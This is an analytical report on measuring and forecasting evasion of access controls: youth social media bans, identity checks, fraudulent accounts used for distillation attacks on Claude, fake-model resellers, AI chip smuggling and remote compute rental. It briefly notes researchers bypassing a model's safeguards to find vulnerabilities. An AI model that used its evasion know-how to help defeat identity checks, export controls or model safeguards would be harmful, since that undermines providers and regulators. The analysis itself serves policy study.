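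Use fell less than account ownership because most children who lost their accounts kept watching without one. About 13 per cent of all the children had an account before the limit and none afterwards. That 13 per cent is made up of 10 per cent who still used a platform and 3 per cent who had stopped. Another 5 per cent had an account in the second survey but not in the first.

The survey has no comparison group, so other changes over those months could have affected the figures. The children were also a few months older the second time, and social media use rises with age, so the limit may have reduced use by somewhat more than the measured fall. Some activity may have moved to messaging services, as the share of children using them at least daily rose from 40.5 to 52.3 per cent, but eSafety found no significant change in how often children used AI chatbots.

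In *Why Bans Fail*, Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect by comparing age groups in a survey of 507 Australians aged 14 to 18, conducted in March and April 2026. In the previous week, 63.8 per cent of the 14- and 15-year-olds had used one of the platforms, compared with 87.1 per cent of those aged 16 to 18. If the younger group would otherwise have matched the older one, 27 per cent of those who would have used the platforms had stopped (1 − 63.8/87.1). Bursztyn and colleagues call this the compliance rate.

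The compliance rate depends heavily on the comparison group. It would be 21 per cent measured against 16-year-olds, only 81 per cent of whom had used a platform, and 35 per cent measured against American 14- and 15-year-olds, 97.5 per cent of whom had. False answers seem to be a smaller problem. When the researchers used a technique that hides what any one person has admitted, the estimate of use barely changed, at 64.5 per cent.

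### The collapse between spring and June

Two of the researchers repeated the survey in June with 792 teenagers. The Max Planck Society's *Social media* reports that past-week use among 14- and 15-year-olds had risen from 64 to 92 per cent and compliance had fallen to 6 per cent. The revised version of the paper, *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans*, gives compliance as about 25 per cent in the first survey and 5 per cent in the second.

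The compliance rates of 27 per cent in spring and 6 per cent in June can't be based on the same comparison figure. Against the spring figure of 87.1 per cent, June's use of 92 per cent would make compliance negative, so a rate of 6 per cent implies a comparison figure of about 98. If that figure came from older Australians, their reported use had also risen by about 11 percentage points. The age limit doesn't apply to them and could hardly explain the rise, so the June sample or questions might have produced higher reported use at every age. If the figure came from American teenagers, the spring rate calculated on the same basis would be 35 per cent instead of 27. The fall in compliance seems large either way, but its exact size is uncertain.

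The overlap between the surveys is also small. Of the 792 teenagers surveyed in June, 423 had taken part in April, and the comparison of compliance among the same people includes only 93. Compliance fell sharply in that group too, so new respondents can't explain the whole change. But 93 people are too few for a precise estimate, and those who answer a second survey may differ from those who don't.

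Device data, which don't depend on what teenagers admit, also show use recovering. Reuters' *One-fifth of Australian teens still use TikTok, SnapChat after social media ban* (2026) reported that use among 13- to 15-year-olds had fallen by February but was still above 20 per cent. The Next Web's *Eight months after Australia's ban, teen TikTok use is down* reported that 26 per cent of that age group were using TikTok by August, one percentage point less than before the limit. The figures come from Qustodio, which makes parental control software, and families who install it may not be typical.

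| What researchers measured | Ages | Comparison | Under the limit | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding an account, March–April | 10–15 | 52.4% | 42.1% | 20% |
| Use in the past four weeks, March–April | 10–15 | 85.9% | 81.5% | 5% |
| Use in the past week, March–April | 14–15 | 87.1% | 63.8% | 27% |
| Use in the past week, June | 14–15 | about 98% (implied) | 92% | 6% |
| TikTok use on devices, August | 13–15 | 27% | 26% | 4% |

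The figures differ partly because they define success differently. A fifteen-year-old who loses her YouTube account but keeps watching without one counts as a success in the first row and a failure in the next three. Those three rows measure use of any of the platforms, even though the law allows her to watch without an account. The surveys also cover different ages and periods, and the regulator compares children with their earlier selves, while Bursztyn and colleagues compare them with older teenagers.

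*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) looked for a sudden change in social media use at the sixteenth birthday. If the limit worked well, teenagers just under 16 should use social media much less than those just over it. Data from 408 adolescents showed no clear break. However, the researchers chose their sample size to detect a drop in daily use from 90 to 45 per cent, so they could easily have missed a drop of 10 or 15 points. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 per cent among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80 to 89 per cent among those over 16, which would fit a moderate effect.

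### The tipping model

Bursztyn and colleagues explain the low compliance using a model in which each teenager will leave social media only if enough others do. They asked a second sample, of 328 teenagers, what share of their peers would have to comply before they did too. The average answer among 14- and 15-year-olds was 68 per cent.

Suppose 27 out of 100 teenagers comply, but only 20 are willing to when compliance is that low. The other seven stop complying. With 20 complying, perhaps only 17 are still willing, so three more stop. The decline ends when the number willing to comply equals the number complying. If *F*(*x*) is the share of teenagers who would comply when a share *x* of their peers do, this happens where *F*(*x*) = *x*.

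The researchers estimated that point at about 15 per cent from the teenagers' answers. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Why Bans Fail* (2026), a summary of the same work, puts it at about 18 per cent. At almost every level of compliance above that point, the share of teenagers willing to comply would have been smaller than the share complying. So even if the government had got two-thirds of them off the platforms, which is the share the average teenager required, the model predicts that many would have gradually returned.

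The model correctly predicted that compliance would fall, though the June rate was well below 15 per cent. In June, half of the teenagers also said they had left at least one platform and returned once they saw that most others were still using it. Social status may also discourage compliance, since 44 per cent of the spring respondents thought that teenagers who complied were less popular and only 5 per cent thought they were more popular.

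The fall could also have happened because teenagers learned how to reopen accounts or because platforms removed fewer accounts. The thresholds are answers to a hypothetical question, and friends may behave alike because similar people become friends. Bursztyn runs a company that develops digital wellness tools, and he and Duckworth hold shares in it, although the paper states that the company had no role in the research.

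The model should apply less strongly to AI. Someone who uses a chatbot for homework gets nearly the same benefit whether or not her friends use it, so she has less reason to keep using it until they stop, or to return when they do. Her friends may still supply her with accounts. A forecaster should hesitate to predict a collapse like the one in June for an AI service, unless people use that service mainly with one another.

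### How much of the failure lay with platforms that never asked

eSafety asked the 357 children who still had accounts why they had kept them. They could give several reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Type of failure | Reason | Share of children with accounts |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Platform had not yet asked for proof of age | 50.2% |
| Between no check and a false pass | Account listed an age of 16 or over | 37.1% |
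| False pass | Platform's check got the age wrong | 18.2% |
| False pass | Child got around the check in another way, excluding VPNs | 12.0% |
| Help from someone else | Parent helped | 10.9% |

The second row is hard to classify. These children gave a false age, but a platform that simply accepts a stated age is hardly checking it, and eSafety had told platforms before the limit began that accepting a stated age would not be enough. Forecasters will conclude that children defeated the checks if they count these children as evaders, but will blame the platforms if they count them as unchecked.

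If every child who gave "not yet asked" as a reason had lost all their accounts, account holding would have fallen to about 21 per cent instead of 42. That is a best case, because many children had accounts on several platforms, some of which had checked them, and other children would have found another way in.

In Barnes and colleagues' study, 66 per cent of the under-16s who used their own accounts reported encountering an age check. This finding and the regulator's can both be true, although they seem to conflict. A girl whom TikTok had checked but YouTube had not would count as checked in one study and unchecked in the other. Barnes and colleagues also counted stating an age as a check, and this was the most common kind.

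Counts of removed accounts are a poor measure of evasion, because one child can have several accounts and open new ones. By August, Meta had removed more than 750,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts, and the regulator, eSafety, gives a total for all platforms in the title of its release, *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*. Yet in the spring survey by Bursztyn and colleagues, 64 per cent of 14- and 15-year-olds had not lost any account.

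Court rulings could still change the share of children whom platforms never check. eSafety has stressed that its survey does not establish that any platform broke the law, because a court would have to find that the platform had failed to take reasonable steps. Stanciuc reported in October that the regulator was preparing a case over five services but had not yet filed one (*Social media ban*, 2026). The High Court heard two challenges to the law in November (ABC News, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026). A forecast for 2027 should therefore give separate figures for a court order that forces platforms to check more users and for a ruling that strikes down the age limit.

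### Searches for sites that check and sites that do not

A provider that checks its users can lose them to one that doesn't. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) measured this with Google searches in American states that require age checks on pornography sites. It compared these with searches in a "synthetic control", a weighted blend of states without such a law, used to estimate what would have happened without one. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest site that complied were down 51 per cent, searches for a large site that did not comply were up 48.1 per cent, and searches for VPNs were up 23.6 per cent.

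The fall of 51 per cent is close to the 54 per cent fall in time on Pornhub that Brown, Davis and Pope found with browsing data. This suggests that search data, which are free and available within days, can give a good early estimate of how much use a complying site will lose. Lang and colleagues also found that searches for the sites closely tracked visits to them between 2020 and 2025.

It is harder to tell from searches where the users went. A 48 per cent rise in searches for one site may not offset a 51 per cent fall for another, because the two may have started at different sizes. The rise in VPN searches also does not show how many people went on to use a VPN, which was true of the searches during Italy's ChatGPT ban as well. A forecaster can use these figures to judge the direction and speed of the response, but needs data on actual use to estimate how much of it was circumvention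 and how much was substitution.

The shift also gives providers a reason to check as few customers as possible. An AI company that asks every customer for a passport will lose some to competitors that ask for no ID. So *u* will probably stay high unless a regulator makes every provider check or a company has its own reasons to be strict.

### Anonymous companies as customers

When the customer is a business, the provider has to find out who owns it. It relies partly on records made when the company was formed, often by an agent who sets up companies for a fee. Under international rules, such agents should establish who their customers really are.

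In *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether agents who set up companies check their customers' identities. Posing as consultants who wanted an untraceable company, they sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 agents in 182 countries. Of the replies, 48 per cent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent asked for no identity documents at all. The researchers varied the emails at random to see what changed the answers. Mentioning the international rules did not make agents more likely to follow them, but offering to pay extra made agents less likely to ask for documents. Agents in tax havens followed the rules more often than agents in rich countries such as the United States and Britain.

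The 22 per cent is a share of replies, so it leaves out agents who ignored the email, who may have been refusing. The researchers also stopped before buying a company, so some agents might have asked for documents later. The experiment is more than a decade old, and many countries have changed their rules since.

Even so, a low failure rate among agents gives little protection against a customer who can try several. If 22 per cent of agents who reply ask for nothing, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one will ask for nothing is 71 per cent among five who reply and 92 per cent among ten. A forecast for business customers should therefore depend on the weakest agents a determined buyer can reach, rather than the average one. This matters for a rule like Anthropic's ownership test, which works only if the company can find out who the owners are.

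### What a false pass costs

Sellers in illegal and semi-legal markets offer accounts that have already passed an identity check, and their prices show how much it costs to evade the check. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which researchers at the University of Cambridge launched in December 2025, tracks the price of the phone verification that many platforms require from new users. In the year to July 2025, the average price was about $4.93 in Japan, 26 cents in the United States and 10 cents in Britain. The researchers link high prices partly to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require identification to buy them.

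A check that costs 10 cents to defeat will stop only people who are barely interested or don't know where to buy a way around it. But these prices are for phone checks. Passing a check that requires a government ID and a live selfie presumably costs more, but the index does not show how much.

The cost of access also depends on how long an account lasts before the provider closes it. Suppose an account costs $30. If the provider closes 10 per cent of such accounts each month, one lasts ten months on average and costs $3 a month. If it closes half of them each month, one lasts two months on average and costs $15 a month. Better detection after the identity check can therefore raise the monthly cost of access fivefold, even if the check stays the same.

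A forecaster can include this monthly cost as part of *k* in the earlier condition for worthwhile circumvention. Someone who gains $200 a month from a restricted model will pay either amount, while a student who gains $5 will pay only the lower one. Price changes are harder to interpret because stricter checks and surges in demand both raise prices, so a forecaster should also look at how many accounts are being traded.

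### Fraudulent accounts at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gives the most detailed public figures on false accounts at an AI company. Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

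These findings come from Anthropic, which says it identified the developers with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. The counts may well be accurate, but outsiders can't check them because Anthropic did not publish the underlying data. The company also has an interest in the conclusion, because the developers compete with it and it uses the findings to argue for export controls.

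The findings also include only the accounts that Anthropic detected, so the real number could be much higher. Anthropic announced them in February and began identity screening in April, so they provide almost no evidence of how well its identity checks work. They are better evidence of what happens without such checks.

The number of accounts is a poor guide to the amount of use. Each account produced about 670 exchanges on average, but MiniMax accounted for roughly four-fifths of the total. For a control meant to slow down a rival's industry, stopping MiniMax would have mattered more than stopping thousands of individuals. Closing accounts one at a time would have made that hard. Anthropic found that a single reseller network was running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and that new accounts replaced the ones Anthropic banned. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's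 campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The same network mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. One account may therefore serve many people, and one buyer may use many accounts, so a forecaster can't infer the number of people from the number of accounts.

### Buyers who do not get the model they paid for

People who buy from an unauthorised reseller may unknowingly get a different model from the one they paid for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial services that sold access to leading models, including in countries where the providers don't offer them, and found 187 research papers that had used these services. Of 92 projects whose public code used a language model through an API, all from two 2024 conferences, 21 relied on at least one such service.

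The researchers then tested eight models on each of three popular services, and compared the answers with the official version's using a method that recognises a model by its patterns of response. Eleven of the 24 combinations failed, and another three gave answers noticeably unlike the official model's. On a set of medical exam questions, for example, the official version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 84 per cent right, while what the three services sold under that name got about 37 per cent.

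A seller can fail the test without having swapped the model, because the method is probabilistic and technical faults can also change the answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore call claims deceptive only where the answers matched a specific other model, and they do not extend their results to the 14 services they didn't test. Some of the 24 combinations involved DeepSeek models, which Chinese users can access legally.

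This result means that more people buy access than get it. Suppose a survey finds that 1,000 people in an excluded country pay a reseller for a restricted model. If the share of genuine models is the same as in these tests, about 540 of them are using it, or 420 if the three doubtful combinations are also fakes. The rest are unknowingly using a substitute. They count as leakage if the aim is to stop people using AI for a task, but not if the aim is to deny them a particular model.

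Providers' counts are too low because they miss the accounts that providers fail to detect. Surveys of buyers can include those users, but they overcount because they also include people who paid a reseller and were cheated without getting access to the model. The gap between the two figures is a reason for forecasters to give a range.

Access through resellers is also unreliable. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time the researchers finished the paper, and 15 were run by individuals who did not clearly identify themselves. A customer whose reseller disappears may lose access and any prepaid money, which lowers the value of circumvention even if the provider never closes an account.

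Skilled buyers are probably more likely to get the genuine model. Zhang and colleagues note that independent services now test whether resellers supply the model they advertise. A developer that buys millions of answers to train its own system has good reason to run such tests and drop a supplier that fails them, but a student who wants help with an essay may never notice that the model is a substitute.

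## Forecasting evasion of export controls on chips and models

A Chinese developer that can't count on getting an American model through a reseller can train its own, if it has enough computing power. The best chips for this are mostly American designs. The developer can buy them from smugglers, buy weaker chips designed to meet the export limits, or rent restricted chips in another country, which was legal until November 2026. A forecast that covered only smuggling would miss much of the computing power that Chinese developers can get despite the controls.

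### From alleged cases to a total

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, gives the most detailed estimate of chip smuggling. It estimates that smuggled chips with the computing capacity of 660,000 Nvidia H100s had reached China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's total computing capacity. On Epoch's numbers, the low end would be about a fifth and the high end more than half.

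Epoch estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways, by counting chips that leave the legitimate supply chain (diversion) and chips that reach a buyer in China (resale). Every smuggled chip has to go through both steps, so the two estimates should be about the same.

Epoch's count of diverted chips covers 12 cases from indictments and press investigations, totalling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost 90 per cent of that total. In one, US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers through a company in Southeast Asia. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the co-founder they charged has pleaded not guilty. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could account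 for only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 missing.

Some allegations are false or exaggerated, and many cases never come to light. Epoch assumes that reports are about 80 per cent accurate and that the detection rate is about 25 per cent. A rough estimate is therefore

282,000 × 0.8 / 0.25 ≈ 900,000

Epoch's own median for this route is much lower, at 530,000, mainly because Epoch also discounts the two largest cases individually. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and that between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips did. Taking the middle of each range reduces the alleged total from 282,000 to about 191,000, which lowers the estimate to about 610,000. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the exact probabilities Epoch gave to other values.

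The detection rate matters more than any of these discounts.

| Detection rate | Estimate from all allegations | Estimate after discounting the two largest cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.26 million | 1.53 million |
| 25% | 900,000 | 610,000 |
| 60% | 380,000 | 250,000 |
| 80% | 280,000 | 190,000 |

Epoch's main text gives a plausible range of 10 to 80 per cent for the detection rate, while a technical note gives 10 to 60. The full diversion estimate runs from 180,000 to 1.6 million, close to the lowest and highest values in the last column, so uncertainty about detection could account for almost all of that range.

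### A detection rate borrowed from other crimes

Nobody has measured what share of chip smuggling is detected. Epoch chose 25 per cent partly because studies had found that about 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud is detected. It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because chip smuggling involves some financial fraud. It also argues that shipments are easier to detect than to stop, because catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments.

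The comparison with tax is loose, however. Evasion is far easier to detect on wages than on cash income, so an average for all tax evasion is a poor guide to a trade with different records. Chip smuggling also involves a few very large schemes, so it matters whether the detection rate is a share of schemes or of chips. Suppose there are 100 schemes, one with 100,000 chips and 99 with 1,000 each. If investigators find the large one and 24 of the others, they have detected 25 per cent of the schemes but 62 per cent of the chips. Dividing the 124,000 chips in known cases by 0.25 would give an estimate of 496,000, about two and a half times the true total of 199,000.

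A lawyer whom Gerut interviewed said that most export investigations take years to develop, so many of the shipments made in 2025 may come to light only in 2027 or later. Anyone counting them in April 2026 should therefore assume a lower detection rate for 2025 than for 2024.

Enforcement is growing as well. Gerut reports that Congress gave the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls, an extra $44 million, and that the administration has asked for enough money to double the workforce. More cases in 2027 would therefore not prove that smuggling had increased. If investigators found 50 per cent of smuggling instead of 25 per cent, known cases would double with no change in the amount of smuggling.

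### Counting sellers in China

The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips that each sells in a year, instead of using a detection rate of this kind. Journalists can find many of the sellers because selling restricted chips is legal within China and sellers have to advertise to find customers. For 2024, Epoch used 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips, or 120,000 chips in all. Epoch assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which brings the total to about 145,000. A few very large sellers could raise the total considerably.

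Epoch put these ranges into a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each uncertain quantity from its likely range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The median is the middle result, and the 90 per cent interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5 per cent of results.

The width of the range depends on whether the random values for different sellers move together. It would be too narrow if each seller's volume varied independently, because high and low values would largely cancel out, and too wide if every seller had the same volume. Epoch combined a shared market-wide factor with separate variation for each seller, which gives a range between the two. The median for both years was about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

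It then averaged the results of the two routes, giving more weight to diversion. The combined median was 660,000, whereas a weighted average of the two medians would be slightly closer to 530,000 than to 700,000. The combined median is higher because both sets of results include some very large values. Suppose each route gave 500,000 two times out of three and 1.4 million otherwise. Each median would be 500,000. But both routes would give the low value together only four times in nine, so the median of their average would be 950,000.

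Averaging the two estimates also narrowed the interval, because an overestimate in one can offset an underestimate in the other. This narrowing is reasonable only if their errors have different causes. Some cases appear in both estimates, and both rely heavily on the same press investigations, so the interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million is probably too narrow. A cautious forecaster could use the outer limits of the two estimates, 180,000 and 2.3 million.

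### How much the estimates agree

An earlier report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, though the number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, 2025). The center's researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s. They called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

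ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* took the CNAS figure for 2024 and added its own for 2025.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years | 90% interval for both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, in H100-equivalents | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, in H100-equivalents | 159,000 | 480,000 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

By Epoch's comparison, its total contains 23 per cent more chips than the combined CNAS and ChinaTalk figures, but 47 per cent more computing capacity. Much of the difference in capacity comes from Epoch's assumption that a larger share of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Blackwell's B200 has about 2.5 times the capacity of an H100. Forecasters therefore need to predict which chips will be smuggled as well as how many.

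The three estimates are not independent, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk built on CNAS's result, Epoch took its ranges for sellers from CNAS, and all three used many of the same news reports. A single case can also change an estimate a great deal. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose by 30 per cent, from 240,000, after the Supermicro charges became public.

Official records show far less smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million, or about 0.5 per cent of the value in the Supermicro case alone. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the volume. Forecasts of "documented smuggling" therefore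 need to specify which kind of document counts.

### What smuggling costs, and where it may go next

According to Epoch's figures, smuggled computing capacity tripled between 2024 and 2025, but the number of smuggled chips rose by only about two-thirds. The rest of the growth came from more powerful chips. Policy also changed in April 2025, when the US government began to require a licence for the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that Chinese companies had been buying legally. The Financial Times found that smugglers moved over $1 billion worth of AI chips in the following three months. Extrapolating the growth from 2024 to 2025 would mean assuming that both the shift to more powerful chips and the change in policy happen again every year.

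Even when smuggling succeeds, the buyer is worse off than a legal buyer. Epoch puts resale prices at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a fixed budget buys half to two-thirds as many chips. Nvidia also says it provides no service or support for diverted systems.

The price difference also shows how much enforcement is needed to deter smugglers. In February 2026, BIS announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials for illegally shipping $126 million worth of chipmaking equipment to China. If a chip smuggler also faced a penalty of twice the value of the goods, and made a profit of half their value, smuggling would be profitable on average unless the chance of a penalty exceeded 25 per cent. If the profit equalled the full value of the goods, the threshold would be 50 per cent.

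These calculations leave out prison, which may deter individuals more than any fine. But the chance of a penalty must be lower than Epoch's detection rate, because that rate includes cases that journalists uncovered but nobody has prosecuted.

### Chips built to the limit

Nvidia legally avoided each of the first two rounds of controls by designing chips for China that fell below the thresholds, an example of bunching. The October 2022 limits applied only to chips that exceeded both a threshold for arithmetic speed and one for the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia made the A800 and H800 by keeping most of the arithmetic speed and reducing the data speed. After BIS closed that gap a year later with a much stricter limit on arithmetic, Nvidia introduced the H20.

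ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s, 116,000 H800s and 1.5 million H20s. Together these provide about 378,000 H100-equivalents, not far below its estimate for smuggling. The 378,000 figure understates the H20's value for some work. The chip has only about 15 per cent of the H200's arithmetic speed, but its large, fast memory suits it to running trained models. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at that task. A forecaster should therefore estimate the lost capability separately for training and for running models.

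The law has since changed several times. The United States lifted its restriction on the H20 in July 2025, but China then restricted imports of the chip. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for licences to export certain chips to China with case-by-case review. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that case-by-case review still applies to the H200, though Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s in China. In both cases, a forecast of chip sales to China based only on American law would have been too high.

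Congress may soon put stricter limits into law. On 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker needed to approve the move agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress has not yet passed the package. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, had already reported a move to add three such measures in July, so buyers have had months to prepare.

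### Computing rented abroad

A company can also use a chip without owning it. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 B200 chips, equivalent to about 37,500 H100s.

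ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that rented computing is a larger source than smuggling.

| Source of China's computing capacity | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Computing rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |

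Smuggling accounts for about 16 per cent of the total in this table, but 25 per cent without rented computing, which Epoch excludes. So part of the difference from Epoch's "about a third" comes from what each group counts as China's capacity.

The rental figure is also the least certain. The large American cloud companies would not tell ChinaTalk how much of their capacity serves Chinese firms, so it relied on reports about individual data centres and added an allowance for those it had missed. ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large-scale training, because of delays in sending data over long distances. Tan, however, reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models.

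For years, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needed a licence to buy a restricted chip but could generally rent one without a licence. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* dates the licence requirement for purchases to November 2023 and notes that BIS restated it in May 2026. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* describes a bill, passed by the House of Representatives in January 2026, to let the government control remote access. Before the bill became law, the Commerce Department announced an interim rule on remote access to restricted chips on 16 November 2026. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports that the rule closes the gap that Chinese companies had been using. Unlicensed rentals covered by the rule are therefore now evasion rather than avoidance.

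The rule is less than three weeks old, so nobody yet knows how much rented computing will continue under it. Four days before the announcement, International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) described a rush to reserve capacity before a crackdown. A researcher who compares rentals just before and just after the rule could overestimate its effect, because the rush will have raised the starting level. Tan notes that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new Southeast Asian capacity for five to seven years, so forecasters also have to predict whether providers will honour those contracts.

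Closing this route will probably increase demand for the others. Suppose the rule ends half of the rented use, about 513,000 H100-equivalents, and customers replace a fifth of what they lose with smuggled chips. That would add about 103,000 H100-equivalents to smuggling, or 21 per cent of Epoch's estimate for 2025, but China would still lose about 410,000 overall. Enforcement could also be difficult, because cloud companies would have to find out who owns their customers, and Tan points out that customers can hide behind shell companies or spread a large job over several data centres.

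### Goods that reach Russia through third countries

Trade statistics can reveal rerouting that investigators have missed. After Western countries restricted exports to Russia in 2022, goods continued to arrive through other countries. Researchers can measure this by estimating excess exports, the amount by which sales to a third country exceed what it would normally have bought.

Suppose European exports of a sanctioned machine part to Russia fall from $100 million a year to $10 million. Exports of the part to three of Russia's neighbours rise from $20 million to $50 million, while exports of similar unsanctioned parts to those countries rise by 25 per cent. At that rate, the neighbours would probably have bought about $25 million worth anyway, so the other $25 million is excess. If all of the excess went on to Russia, it replaced about 28 per cent of the $90 million in lost trade.

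The estimate of rerouting depends on the comparison goods. If companies also reroute unsanctioned parts, perhaps because direct transport has become difficult, the normal level will look too high and the excess too small. Some of the excess may also stay in the neighbouring countries, which would make the estimate too high. The method also misses Russian buyers who switch to Chinese parts, because that is substitution rather than rerouting.

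Total imports don't show what share of the lost trade Russia replaced. Gerut cites a US Senate report that Russia imported $8.8 billion worth of materials for military production between January and October 2023. That is a large continuing supply, but the figure doesn't show how much larger it would have been without the restrictions, or how much of the value came from higher prices. Ukraine's anti-corruption agency traced 72 per cent of 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons to the United States. That percentage covers only components that arrived, so it doesn't show how much of the lost trade they replaced either.

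The subtraction also works for AI chips. In the Megaspeed case, investigators compared the chips a company imported with the chips at its sites. For a whole country, they would compare imports of AI servers with the capacity of its data centres. As in the Russian case, though, a gap shows only that goods are missing, and Epoch was right to allow that perhaps none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China.

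A replacement rate for Russian weapons parts would be a poor starting estimate for AI chips. Many of the parts are cheap, ordinary electronics that countless distributors sell, among the nearly one trillion chips sold worldwide each year. AI servers are expensive and come from a small number of manufacturers, so a supplier has a better chance of noticing a suspicious order. In a case Gerut describes, prosecutors allege that three people tried to buy $170 million worth of servers for China, and one company's compliance checks stopped the purchase. But shipments of AI chips are also worth far more, which gives smugglers more reason to keep trying.

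### An order the provider could not apply

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to the use of AI models as well. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of one model, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

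The order applied to foreigners living in the United States as well as those abroad. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that it included the company's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched off both models for everyone that day, including Americans.

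Anthropic could already block countries, but a regional block goes by a user's location, so it can't identify a French engineer in Boston. If 50 million foreign nationals had tried to use the models, a nationality check that stopped 99 per cent of them would still have let 500,000 through, each a possible violation. Serving only Americans would have brought in revenue, but cutting off every user was the only quick way to be sure of complying.

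The order was much broader than its stated purpose. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Anthropic already excluded customers in China and Russia, so it could have used its existing, imperfect block to comply with an order limited to those countries.

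The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic says that less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 made almost no difference to what attackers could do on that task. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, and its tests don't show what an attacker might have achieved with a more serious bypass of the safeguards.

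On 26 June the government exempted a list of organisations and their foreign employees from the order, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the number of exempt institutions at more than 100. Anthropic could apply this exemption because it had to recognise approved organisations, not the nationality of each employee. On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July with a new safeguard against the reported technique, while Anthropic continued to restrict Mythos 5 to selected partners.

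Lawyers doubted that the department had the authority to issue the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS had published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 under which remote use of software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. But a provider facing immediate penalties can't wait for a court to rule, so a legally doubtful control can still take full effect for a time.

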